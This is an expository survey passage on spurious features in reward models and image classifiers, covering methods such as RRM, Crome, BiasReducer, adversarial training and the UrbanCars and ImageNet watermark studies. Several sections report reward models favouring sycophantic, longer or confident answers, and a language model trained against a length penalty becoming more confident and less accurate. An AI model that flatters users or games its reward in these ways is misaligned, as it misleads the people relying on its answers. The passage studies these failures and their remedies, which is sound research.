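Suppose a reward model has learned to add 0.01 points per word to its score for quality. A correct answer of 100 words with a quality of 2 gets 3 points, while a wrong answer of 300 words with a quality of 1 gets 4. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the correct answer a 27% chance of being preferred, compared with 73% without the length term.

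A length term like this can make the model more accurate on its training data. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, point out that if 80% of preferred answers are longer, a model can be right 80% of the time just by picking the longer one. In their training data, the longer answer won about 60% of the time. Annotators may like length for its own sake, or longer answers may be more complete, and we can't tell which from their choices alone. Bold type and bullet points raise the same problem. So does agreement with the user. Annotators may favour answers that flatter them, but users are also often right.

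These biases persist in recent reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on questions each model could otherwise answer correctly. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it 24% to 63% of the time. In another test, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

### Controlling length directly

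In the simplest remedy, developers name length as the irrelevant feature and subtract a penalty for it. In the example, a penalty of 0.01 points per word would cancel the length term exactly, but in practice nobody knows the right size. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) describes such penalties as heuristic. It describes R-DPO the same way, which adds a similar term to *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). DPO trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers without scoring them during training.

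ODIN, a method from 2024, learns two scores instead. Training encourages one to correlate with length and the other to be independent of it, and only the second is used to train the language model. This avoids choosing a fixed penalty but still covers only length. Liu and colleagues argue that nobody can list every spurious feature, since a reward model might also exploit emojis or an opening phrase.

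### Swapping answers between prompts

RRM, short for "robust reward model", replaces the list of features with a general principle the researchers chose: anything that makes an answer look good regardless of the prompt is irrelevant.

The method combines each training example with two others picked at random, which gives six answers for each prompt. It then labels new pairs by these rules:

- If one answer was written for the prompt and the other wasn't, the first one wins.
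- If neither was written for the prompt, they tie.

For a prompt about baking a cake, either of the original cake answers beats an answer about tax law, however long or well formatted the tax answer is. An answer about tax law ties with one about football. Each example yields eight pairs in which a relevant answer beats an irrelevant one and six ties between irrelevant answers, while the original pair keeps its label. An answer in bold type therefore wins under its own prompt but loses or ties under other prompts.

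Most of these pairs are easy, so Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those where its probability was off by at least 0.2. This expanded the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. In the new set, winning answers were slightly shorter on average than losing ones.

On Reward-Bench, a test in which reward models pick the better of two answers, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose most on difficult chat questions (from 51.5% to 65.6%) but fell on reasoning (from 94.6% to 90.6%). The researchers then used each reward model to choose training pairs for DPO. The next table compares the resulting language models' answers with GPT-4's. The length-controlled win rate uses a statistical model to estimate the win rate without the effect of answer length.

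| Reward model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 37.1% | 48.3% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 43.2% | 51.7% | 1,722 |

ODIN improved the length-controlled result but lowered the ordinary result. The ordinary result may have fallen because the judge favored long answers, or because ODIN's shorter answers left out something useful. RRM improved both results. Its ties contributed little, so most of the improvement came from pairs in which only one answer fits the prompt.

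Liu and colleagues state that training on the added pairs removes the effect of irrelevant features on the predicted preference, but the pairs don't guarantee this. A reward model could give every off-topic answer 0 points and every on-topic answer 5 points plus 0.01 per word. It would label all the added pairs correctly but still score the longer of two on-topic answers higher. Only the original pairs compare two on-topic answers, and length still predicts the winner in those pairs.

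The experimental results are consistent with this partial protection. When the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the winning answers in the training data, RRM was less likely than the ordinary model to choose answers with that phrase. But *Alignment Tampering* (2026) found that reward models built with RRM and two other robust methods were all biased towards answers containing the word "AI". A model built with one of the other two methods favoured the "AI" answer in 96.8% of pairs.

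### Naming what matters instead

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Crome. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, first lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites good answers to be worse in one attribute and poor answers to be better in one. Each original and its rewrite form a pair, much like the edited film reviews of Kaushik and colleagues, except that a model chooses both the attribute and the edit.

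For ties, Crome attaches an unrelated question to two answers, much as RRM does. With $\Delta$ for the difference between two scores, the loss is

$$-\sum_{\text{preferences}}\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The paper prints the tie term with the opposite sign, which would reward large score differences in tied pairs. With the sign corrected, a tied pair with equal scores has a loss of 0.69, while one whose scores differ by 2 has a loss of 1.13.

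The table gives accuracy on Reward-Bench for reward models based on Gemma-2-9B, all trained on the same collection of preferences.

| Category | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average, including ordinary chat | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

RRM's effects on safety and reasoning are the reverse of those in the RRM paper, which used a different, larger training set. Crome had a higher average than RRM with all three base models, but with Qwen2.5-7B it was about 3 points behind on difficult chat. Crome was also more accurate on 21 of 23 changes that preserve an answer's meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. When a weaker model replaced Gemini, Crome's average was still higher than RRM's (85.2% against 82.5%).

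Like RRM's ties, ties under an unrelated question don't show that style is irrelevant when both answers are on topic. A variant of Crome addresses this by rewriting the worse answer to have the better one's content while keeping its own style, then labelling the rewrite and the better answer as a tie. The tie label is a direct judgement that two answers to the same prompt are equally good. This variant did best on the meaning-preserving changes, while the version with unrelated questions did best on Reward-Bench.

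Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the rewritten answer doesn't always match the better one's content. When it doesn't, the tie label is wrong. The label also depends on the list of relevant attributes. If the list omits warmth, for example, a tie between a warm answer and a cold one trains the reward model to ignore warmth.

### Penalties on a named feature

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply the penalties of Veitch and colleagues to reward models. Developers name a feature, such as length, and sort the answers into bins by its value. Training then minimises

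$$-\sum\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\,P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, and $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. The unconditional version corresponds to Veitch and colleagues' overall penalty, and the conditional one to their within-class penalty, with preferred and rejected answers as the classes.

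The researchers also tested the penalties on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. They put "Yes, you are right." before the correct answer in 80% of the training pairs and before the wrong answer in the rest. They then trained a language model against each reward model and sampled 50 answers per test prompt. With the ordinary reward model, all 50 answers were sycophantic for 92.7% of prompts. That share fell to 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and to 19.8% with the conditional one.

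The conditional penalty suits this data better, for the same reason that the within-class penalty suited film ratings. In the training data, 80% of the answers that begin with the phrase are correct, so even a reward model that scored only correctness would give them higher scores on average. Wang and colleagues nevertheless derive the unconditional penalty from their causal diagram and add the conditional one as a variant.

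Neither version of the penalty was better on every test. In a test on film reviews, the named features were topics such as music and acting, and the training data linked one topic to positive ratings. The conditional penalty reduced the bias most, but its average accuracy on reviews that mentioned a topic was 58%, compared with 74% for the ordinary reward model and 88% for the unconditional penalty. On restaurant reviews, the conditional penalty's accuracy was 98% to 99%. Wang and colleagues leave explaining this difference to future work.

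### When length is part of quality

An answer may be long because it covers more of what the person asked for. A reward model whose scores must be independent of length cannot give credit for that extra content. A reasonable goal is therefore *partial invariance*, in which a feature may correlate with higher scores, but changing only that feature does not change the score.

For school mathematics, Fein and colleagues ask only that length make no difference when correctness is fixed, and they reject overall neutrality towards length. For each problem, they compared a wrong answer with a concise correct answer and with a wordy correct one. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the concise correct ones 171, and the wordy correct ones 477. An unbiased model would choose the correct answer equally often in both comparisons.

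The oldest of the five reward models chose the wordy correct answers more often than the concise ones. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to avoid a length bias, favoured short answers instead and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

To correct both faults, the researchers use almost the same projection as P-ClArC. They remove the direction that separates wordy from concise correct answers, and $\alpha$ sets how much of it they remove. On a general benchmark, full correction ($\alpha=1$) reduced the oldest model's correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. For one of the newer models, it raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.31, as one would expect after an overcorrection. Average accuracy on that benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

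Removing only part of a feature sometimes works better than removing all of it. In another experiment, Fein and colleagues attached a low, medium or high confidence rating to each answer. They then measured the correlation between the rating a reward model favoured and whether the model had ranked the correct answer first. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the whole confidence direction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, removing half of it raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.33, but removing all of it lowered the correlation to 0.10, so that model's preference for confident answers evidently contained useful information.

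Agreement with the user was harder to separate from quality. Every correction of this kind that reduced agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused other harm. This makes sense because agreeing is a mistake only when the user is wrong, and a fixed direction doesn't encode whether the user is wrong.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, choose the corrections separately for each dataset. Their list has seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emojis. They change only the weights $w$ with which the last layer turns a representation into a score:

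$$w'=w-\lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C$$

where $C$ is the direction in which representations change with the feature. For each feature, they pick the $\lambda$ that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out preferences within a fixed budget. The budget limits how much useful information the correction can remove. But if annotators favoured long answers, the held-out preferences do too, so removing a real bias can also look like a loss of accuracy.

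The method ranks the features by how much they affect the scores on a new set of answers, without using data on which answers people prefer, and combines several corrections. Across five reward models, it raised accuracy on three benchmarks designed to expose such biases by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. Further training with RRM's method raised accuracy by 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points. The style features that mislead a reward model depend on the answers it judges. On the benchmark with the largest gain, built from chatbot comparisons in which style and human preference conflict, the single correction that looked best on the original data added 10.1 points, while choosing one correction for each dataset added 15.7.

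Other 2026 methods also correct an already trained reward model using features chosen beforehand. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) suppresses internal features linked to style, which raised accuracy by 7.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that pits content against style. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers five features, including length and the number of paragraphs.

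### Searching for biases nobody has named

Some reward model biases are too odd for people to think of listing. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) have a language model propose biases in words and refine them over several rounds. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading public reward model, often wrongly favoured answers with redundant spacing or invented content.

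*RewardExplainer* (2026) finds candidate spurious features by explaining individual scores. Using only 50 pairs of answers, it produced six candidates, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Fine-tuning on data built from these candidates made three reward models more robust on two tests of bias and mostly preserved their general accuracy.

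A pattern that UNMASK discovers isn't necessarily a fault. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to the preference benchmark RewardBench2, length and formatting dominated the patterns in one subset. In the safety subset, the strongest pattern was an apologetic refusal, which predicted the label without exception. But refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, so a reward model that learned to ignore refusals would be worse. Ravuru and Srivastava also left out the stage that checks whether a model uses a pattern.

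*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2026) introduces REFORM, a method that does not need a list of features. REFORM uses the reward model to search for answers that the model scores wrongly, such as variants of a good answer that get a low score, and then fine-tunes the model on them. This improved robustness by 35% to 45% on average. The quality of the resulting answers did not drop when the researchers used the fine-tuned reward model to select answers and to train language models.

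### Training against the corrected reward

A reward model can do well on held-out preferences and still fail as a training signal, as with Tien and colleagues' robots. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show this in *Reward Bias Substitution* with an ordinary length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens.

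| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but they became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty had left both confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty was responsible. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and there was no reliable change in sycophancy. Confidence probably rose because expressions of doubt add words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher.

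Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can rule out such a substitution, even if the true quality of every answer is known. In their construction, the same correction, with identical benchmark results, succeeds for one starting language model and fails for another. They recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two language models, or to select the best of each model's answers, and then measuring quality, length, confidence and sycophancy.

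None of the 30 surveyed studies of bias correction reported enough to establish success by this standard. Five showed a loss of quality in some setting. Twelve showed that quality improved after selection or training but didn't track the other features closely enough, and the rest didn't measure quality at that stage.

*BiasReducer* appeared after this survey and comes closer to the standard. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two language models against one reward model, before and after correcting it, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated quality from 1 to 10.

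| Language model | Reward model | Quality | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Corrected | 4.53 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Corrected | 4.01 | 0.03 | 291 |

The corrections for length and sycophancy persisted through training, with no clear loss of quality. But these results don't include separate measures of stated confidence or factual accuracy, both of which the length penalty harmed.

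## When the list of irrelevant changes is incomplete or wrong

The length penalty in the previous section made a language model's answers shorter but also more confident and less accurate. Image classifiers can go wrong in a similar way when people correct one spurious feature but not another. Waterbirds has only one deliberate spurious feature, and the error bound for named features assumes a single misaligned function, but ordinary photographs can contain many spurious features.

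*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a set of images built to study this problem. Each image shows a car against a background, with another object beside it, and the task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training data, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object, such as a stop sign. Country cars appear with country backgrounds, such as forest roads, and country objects, such as cows, at the same rates. The two correlations are independent, so neither the background nor the object matches the car in only 0.25% of the training images.

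The table shows how many points accuracy drops when one or both features point to the wrong class, compared with accuracy on a test set with the same mix as the training data.

| Method | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| CutMix (pastes patches between images) | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| Learning from Failure | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
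| JTT, first model trained for one pass | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, first model trained for two passes | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

In "A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma", training with Group DRO using labels for only one spurious feature reduced reliance on that feature but more than doubled the drop in accuracy caused by the other.

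Just Train Twice (JTT) trains without labels for the misleading features, but which feature it corrects depends on when its first model stops training. After one pass through the data, an ordinary model's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of the balanced validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The first model's mistakes are therefore mainly on images with mismatched backgrounds at first, and less so later. Environment inference (EIIL) showed the same reversal.

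### Why correcting one feature can expose another

In all the JTT and Group DRO rows, accuracy improved on the images where both features mislead, even when one of the other columns got worse. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains this pattern with a linear model in which each feature adds to or subtracts from a total. If the relevant feature has strength $s_c$ and each uncorrected spurious feature has strength $s_j$, the model is right when

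$$s_c+\sum_{\text{helpful}}s_j-\sum_{\text{misleading}}s_j>0$$

Suppose the car itself has a strength of 2, the background 4 and the object 3. When only the object misleads, the total is $2+4-3=3$, and the model is right. If training removes the background's influence, the total falls to $2-3=-1$, and the model is wrong because the background no longer offsets the object. When both features mislead, removing the background's influence raises the total from $-5$ to $-1$, so the model is still wrong, but by less.

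In this model, correcting another feature never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can harm particular groups. The list doesn't have to be complete, as long as the relevant feature is stronger than all the uncorrected spurious features combined. For example, if the car had a strength of 3.5, correcting only the background would be enough. But someone who doesn't know what is missing from the list can't easily tell whether this condition holds.

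Alavi also tested real networks. In a version of Waterbirds with a second spurious feature, a watermark, correcting only the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, and correcting both features raised it to 98.2%. But correcting only the background also lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. This side effect was much larger in a test with eight spurious features added to pictures of cats and dogs. Correcting four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 percentage points on images where only the other four were misleading.

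### A watermark that nobody had listed

Li and colleagues also found a spurious feature in ImageNet, which researchers had used for more than a decade. Many training photographs in the "carton" class have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often with the name of a carton factory. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has one, so ordinary validation doesn't measure how a watermark affects a model's predictions for other images.

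Adding a transparent watermark to every validation photograph reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The model labelled a watermarked goldfish as a carton, for example. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across the models tested. Even versions of CLIP that had not trained on ImageNet were 12 to 16 points more accurate at recognising cartons when the watermark was present, probably because the web images they trained on included similar photographs.

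The evidence that correcting one feature strengthens another is weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures reduced reliance on texture, but the watermark's boost to carton accuracy grew from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so a difference of six points is only three photographs. Over all classes, the drop in accuracy caused by the watermark hardly changed (25.4 points before and 25.9 after).

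### One last layer for each known feature

The proposed remedy, *Last Layer Ensemble*, uses one kind of image alteration, such as swapping backgrounds, for each known spurious feature. It trains a separate last layer on each kind of altered image and another on the originals, all using the same representation. Another classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new image resembles, and the method uses that estimate to weight the layers' class scores.

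Li and colleagues use separate layers because one alteration can interfere with another. For example, changing an image's texture can make its watermark stand out more. On ImageNet, the method reduced the watermark drop from 25.4 to 6.2 points and the background drop from 5.2 to 3.8, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. A single last layer trained on all the altered images reduced the watermark drop nearly as much (to 6.7 points) but barely reduced the background drop (to 5.1).

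The method doesn't need labels for individual images, but someone must know how many spurious features there are and how to alter each one, so it would not have helped with the watermark before anyone discovered it.

Later methods with less information have mostly done worse on UrbanCars. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports 71.6% worst-group accuracy for its own method, while Li and colleagues' figures imply 90.8% for Last Layer Ensemble on images where both features mislead. But comparisons between papers are rough, since Deep Feature Reweighting with both sets of labels scored about 45% in Li and colleagues' runs and 86.9% in Alavi's.

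Alavi's own method, PEEL, trains on edited images without an ensemble. It scored 94.1% on UrbanCars when it could choose from a hand-made list of exact edits. A version that used AI models to infer the features from the classifier's mistakes and then edit the images scored 72.0%, against 20.0% for ordinary training. Naming the features was easier than editing the images. In the background tests, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background to the other type.

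ShortcutProbe, which needs neither edits nor group labels, reached 88.5% in the same comparison. On a harder dataset of dogs and backgrounds, however, it scored 32.7%, slightly below ordinary training. A method that does well without a list on one benchmark may therefore not do well on another.

### Edits that change the right answer

A list can also include changes that matter. To study such mistakes, Alavi pasted a bird of the other class into 5% of the edited training images and kept the old label. When only the background was corrected, these mistakes lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. They made the bird less predictive of the label in training, so the network relied more on the watermark, which was still uncorrected.

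The theory gives the share of wrong edits that a model can tolerate. Suppose the two classes are equally common, the relevant feature matches the label 95% of the time and one uncorrected feature matches it 80% of the time. A share $\delta$ of wrong edits lowers the 95% to $0.95(1-\delta)+0.05\,\delta$, which stays above 0.80 as long as $\delta$ is below about 17%. If every spurious feature is corrected, the limit rises to 50%, so an incomplete list leaves less room for wrong entries. Unequal classes lower both limits. For the Waterbirds test, they were about 3% and 21% respectively, close to where accuracy collapsed.

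### Treating nearby images as the same

*Adversarial training* was developed in response to *adversarial examples*, images altered so slightly that people see no difference but the network changes its answer. For every image, it treats any other image within the same small pixel distance as similar enough to share its label, without anyone looking at the two.

One common distance is the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a limit of $\varepsilon=0.3$ allows every pixel to become up to 0.3 lighter or darker. Training then minimises the average loss under the worst allowed change $\Delta$:

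$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta(x+\Delta),y)$$

This is worst-case data augmentation, with $Q(x)$ now containing every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. A typical procedure searches for the worst image by changing each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, trimming any change that exceeds the limit, and repeating these steps a few times.

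The rule is wrong whenever an allowed change alters what people see. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this on the handwritten digits of MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). For each of 100 digits, a program looked for the nearest training image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to resemble it as closely as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits.

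At a limit of 0.4, at least 70% of the people who saw a digit agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatic edits and 88% of the manual ones. At 0.3, the figures were 21% and 26%. The researchers then tested networks on edits that had changed people's answers. At the 0.3 limit, an ordinary network agreed with people's new label on 33% of these images, while a network adversarially trained at that limit agreed on none. These percentages come from few images, but every robust model in the comparison did worse than the ordinary one.

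Another model was mathematically proven to keep at least 87% accuracy under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 50 manual edits, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it measured accuracy against the original label, even when the change had turned a 3 into a 5.

Tramèr and colleagues found that choosing a smaller limit did not solve the problem. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary network on the altered digits. These digits differed from the originals by more than the training limit, so the networks had learned to ignore larger changes than the rule required.

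### No simple distance matches what people see

The distance measure can be a problem as well as the choice of $\varepsilon$. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with human labels if every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different one. The number of changed pixels is not an aligned distance, because changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5, whereas shifting the same 3 sideways can change many more pixels and leave it a 3.

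Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that alters the human label of $x$. If the limit is below $\varepsilon^*(x)$, training doesn't protect against larger changes that people would consider harmless, such as the shift. If the limit is above it, training penalises the model for responding to a change that alters the label. This training objective therefore can't prevent both kinds of failure, although the argument doesn't prove that every model must fail in one of these ways.

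They also show that finding an aligned distance is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone with such a distance and one labelled example per class could classify a new image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

Training with too large a limit doesn't ruin ordinary accuracy, because a dataset can contain spurious features that are very robust to pixel changes. Suppose the relevant feature $x_1$ is either $0.5$ or $-0.5$, and a spurious feature $x_2$ is either $1$ or $-1$ and has the same sign as $x_1$ in 95% of the training data. A change of 0.99 can reverse the sign of $x_1$ but not of $x_2$, so adversarial training at that limit favours the spurious feature. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to whether a digit is an 8, and it is robust to changes of 0.4.

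When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits. These networks still did worse than the ordinary network at large limits, so adding a few correct entries to the list didn't make up for the wrong one.

### Networks that ignore too much

Ordinary training can also produce *excessive invariance*, in which a network ignores changes that matter to people. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, using a network they could run backwards. Its output has two parts, the class scores $z_s$ and the remaining information $z_n$, which together determine the image exactly. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining information from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked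 like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as it gave the first.

"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" attributes networks' failure to use relevant features to the usual training loss, which gives a network no reason to use further evidence once it can predict the label. One experiment added a single pixel to each handwritten digit in the training set, at a position that indicated the class, and left the pixel out of the test images. An ordinary ResNet made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8% of the test images, because it had learned to rely on the pixel and ignore the digit.

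Their remedy adds a second classifier that tries to predict the label from $z_n$, and trains the main network to make that classifier fail. This pushes all the evidence about the class into $z_s$, including the shape of the digit. In their reversible network, the error without the pixel fell from 57.1% to 34.7%. Nobody had to name the pixel, but the method only encourages the network to use the digit as well, and doesn't remove the pixel's influence.

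### Images that divide robust models

Adversarially trained networks share some human invariances. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether they also divide images into categories as people do, using four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers. They took two classifiers at a time and searched an image generator for pictures that the two confidently labelled differently, for instance one as "lion" and the other as "container ship". The search produced 1,008 images, using pairs of labels from eight classes. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each image.

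Each classifier agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images made so that it and another model would disagree. Confusing images can't explain this low agreement, because a person's choice matched the majority answer of the other nine people 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the classifiers agreed with them only 45% to 55% of the time.

The researchers chose images on which the two targeted classifiers gave different answers, and participants had to pick one of those answers. Average agreement with people across the four classifiers therefore had to be about 50%, whatever people chose. One classifier could still have done much better than the others, since in simulations where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The study thus shows that none of the four has human-like category boundaries,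 but it doesn't show how often they disagree with people on ordinary photographs.

The researchers also tested 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the images. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. This is better evidence of a general gap between robust models and people, although the images still came from a search for disagreements between robust models. Among the 17, models with higher adversarial accuracy didn't agree more closely with people.

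The study also does not show that adversarial training is useless for human alignment, since all these models had received it. Reznik and colleagues mention earlier work on simpler images in which people tended to agree with the robust model when its output differed from an ordinary model's.

Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues, in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, show how much a network's measured agreement with human perception depends on the test images. They started from random noise and changed it until a network represented it almost exactly as it represented a given photograph. They then used an automatic measure of perceived similarity to check whether the resulting image looked more like the photograph than like the starting noise. The table gives the share of images that did, for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

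| How the search treated appearance | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 0% | 63% |
| Favoured natural-looking images | 21% | 79% |
| Favoured images unlike the photograph | 1% | 0.3% |

Adversarial training brought this network much closer to human perception in the first two tests, but in the third, both networks looked almost completely unlike people. A worst-case search can prove that mismatches exist, but it gives little evidence of how common they are.

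### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Even when a pixel limit is small enough to preserve everything people see, adversarial training may discard useful information. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, treat a feature $f$ as a number computed from an image, with labels $y$ of $1$ or $-1$. The feature is *useful* if it is correlated with the label, and *robust* if it remains so under the worst allowed change:

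$$\mathbb E[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho>0\qquad\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\min_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon}y\,f(x+\Delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A *useful non-robust feature* meets the first condition but not the second. Ilyas and colleagues showed that such features exist. They gave each training photograph a random new class and altered its pixels slightly until an ordinary network predicted that class. A picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog. They then trained a new network on these images with their new labels, and it did well on ordinary test photographs with correct labels. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also distinguish real cats from real dogs.

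*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use predictive features from those that exploit a blind spot in one particular network. The patterns may also be less strange than they look, since *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) finds that some are entangled with features people can recognise.

People regard two photographs that differ only in an invisible pattern as the same, so similarity judgements would normally exclude such patterns. It is reasonable to accept this because an attacker can change the pattern without anybody noticing, and a person can't check a prediction that depends on it. The pattern may also be an artefact of how someone collected or processed the photographs.

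Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, add that non-robust features may be useful only for one kind of training. They made one version of CIFAR-10 with robust features and another with non-robust features, then trained networks on each in four ways, three of which used no labels. They tested each network's representation with a simple classifier and compared its accuracy with the accuracy it reached when the network was trained on the original images. With robust features, the classifier kept at least 79% of that accuracy under every method, but with non-robust features it kept only 31% under the worst method. This suggests that non-robust features work like shortcuts, although a pattern can be good evidence about a label without helping a network reconstruct missing parts of an image.

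The main argument for keeping these features is that they predict the label on new photographs from the same source, so removing them can lower accuracy. In Nanda and colleagues' comparison, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and an adversarially trained one classified 62.8% correctly. However, the adversarial training allowed fairly large changes to the images, so it may also have stopped the model from using evidence that people can see.

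Which argument is stronger depends on where the label comes from. A photograph belongs to the class "cat" because people see a cat in it, so their judgement is a natural standard for which changes matter. But a biopsy or the later course of the disease can settle whether a scan shows cancer. If doctors judged two scans alike because they couldn't see an early sign of the disease in one of them, training on that judgement would teach a model to ignore the sign. The same could happen in research on molecules or materials, where the purpose may be to find patterns that no scientist has recognised.

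An invisible pattern could also come from the scanner. Researchers can check this by testing the pattern on scans from other hospitals and machines, and by comparing scans of the same patient from different machines.
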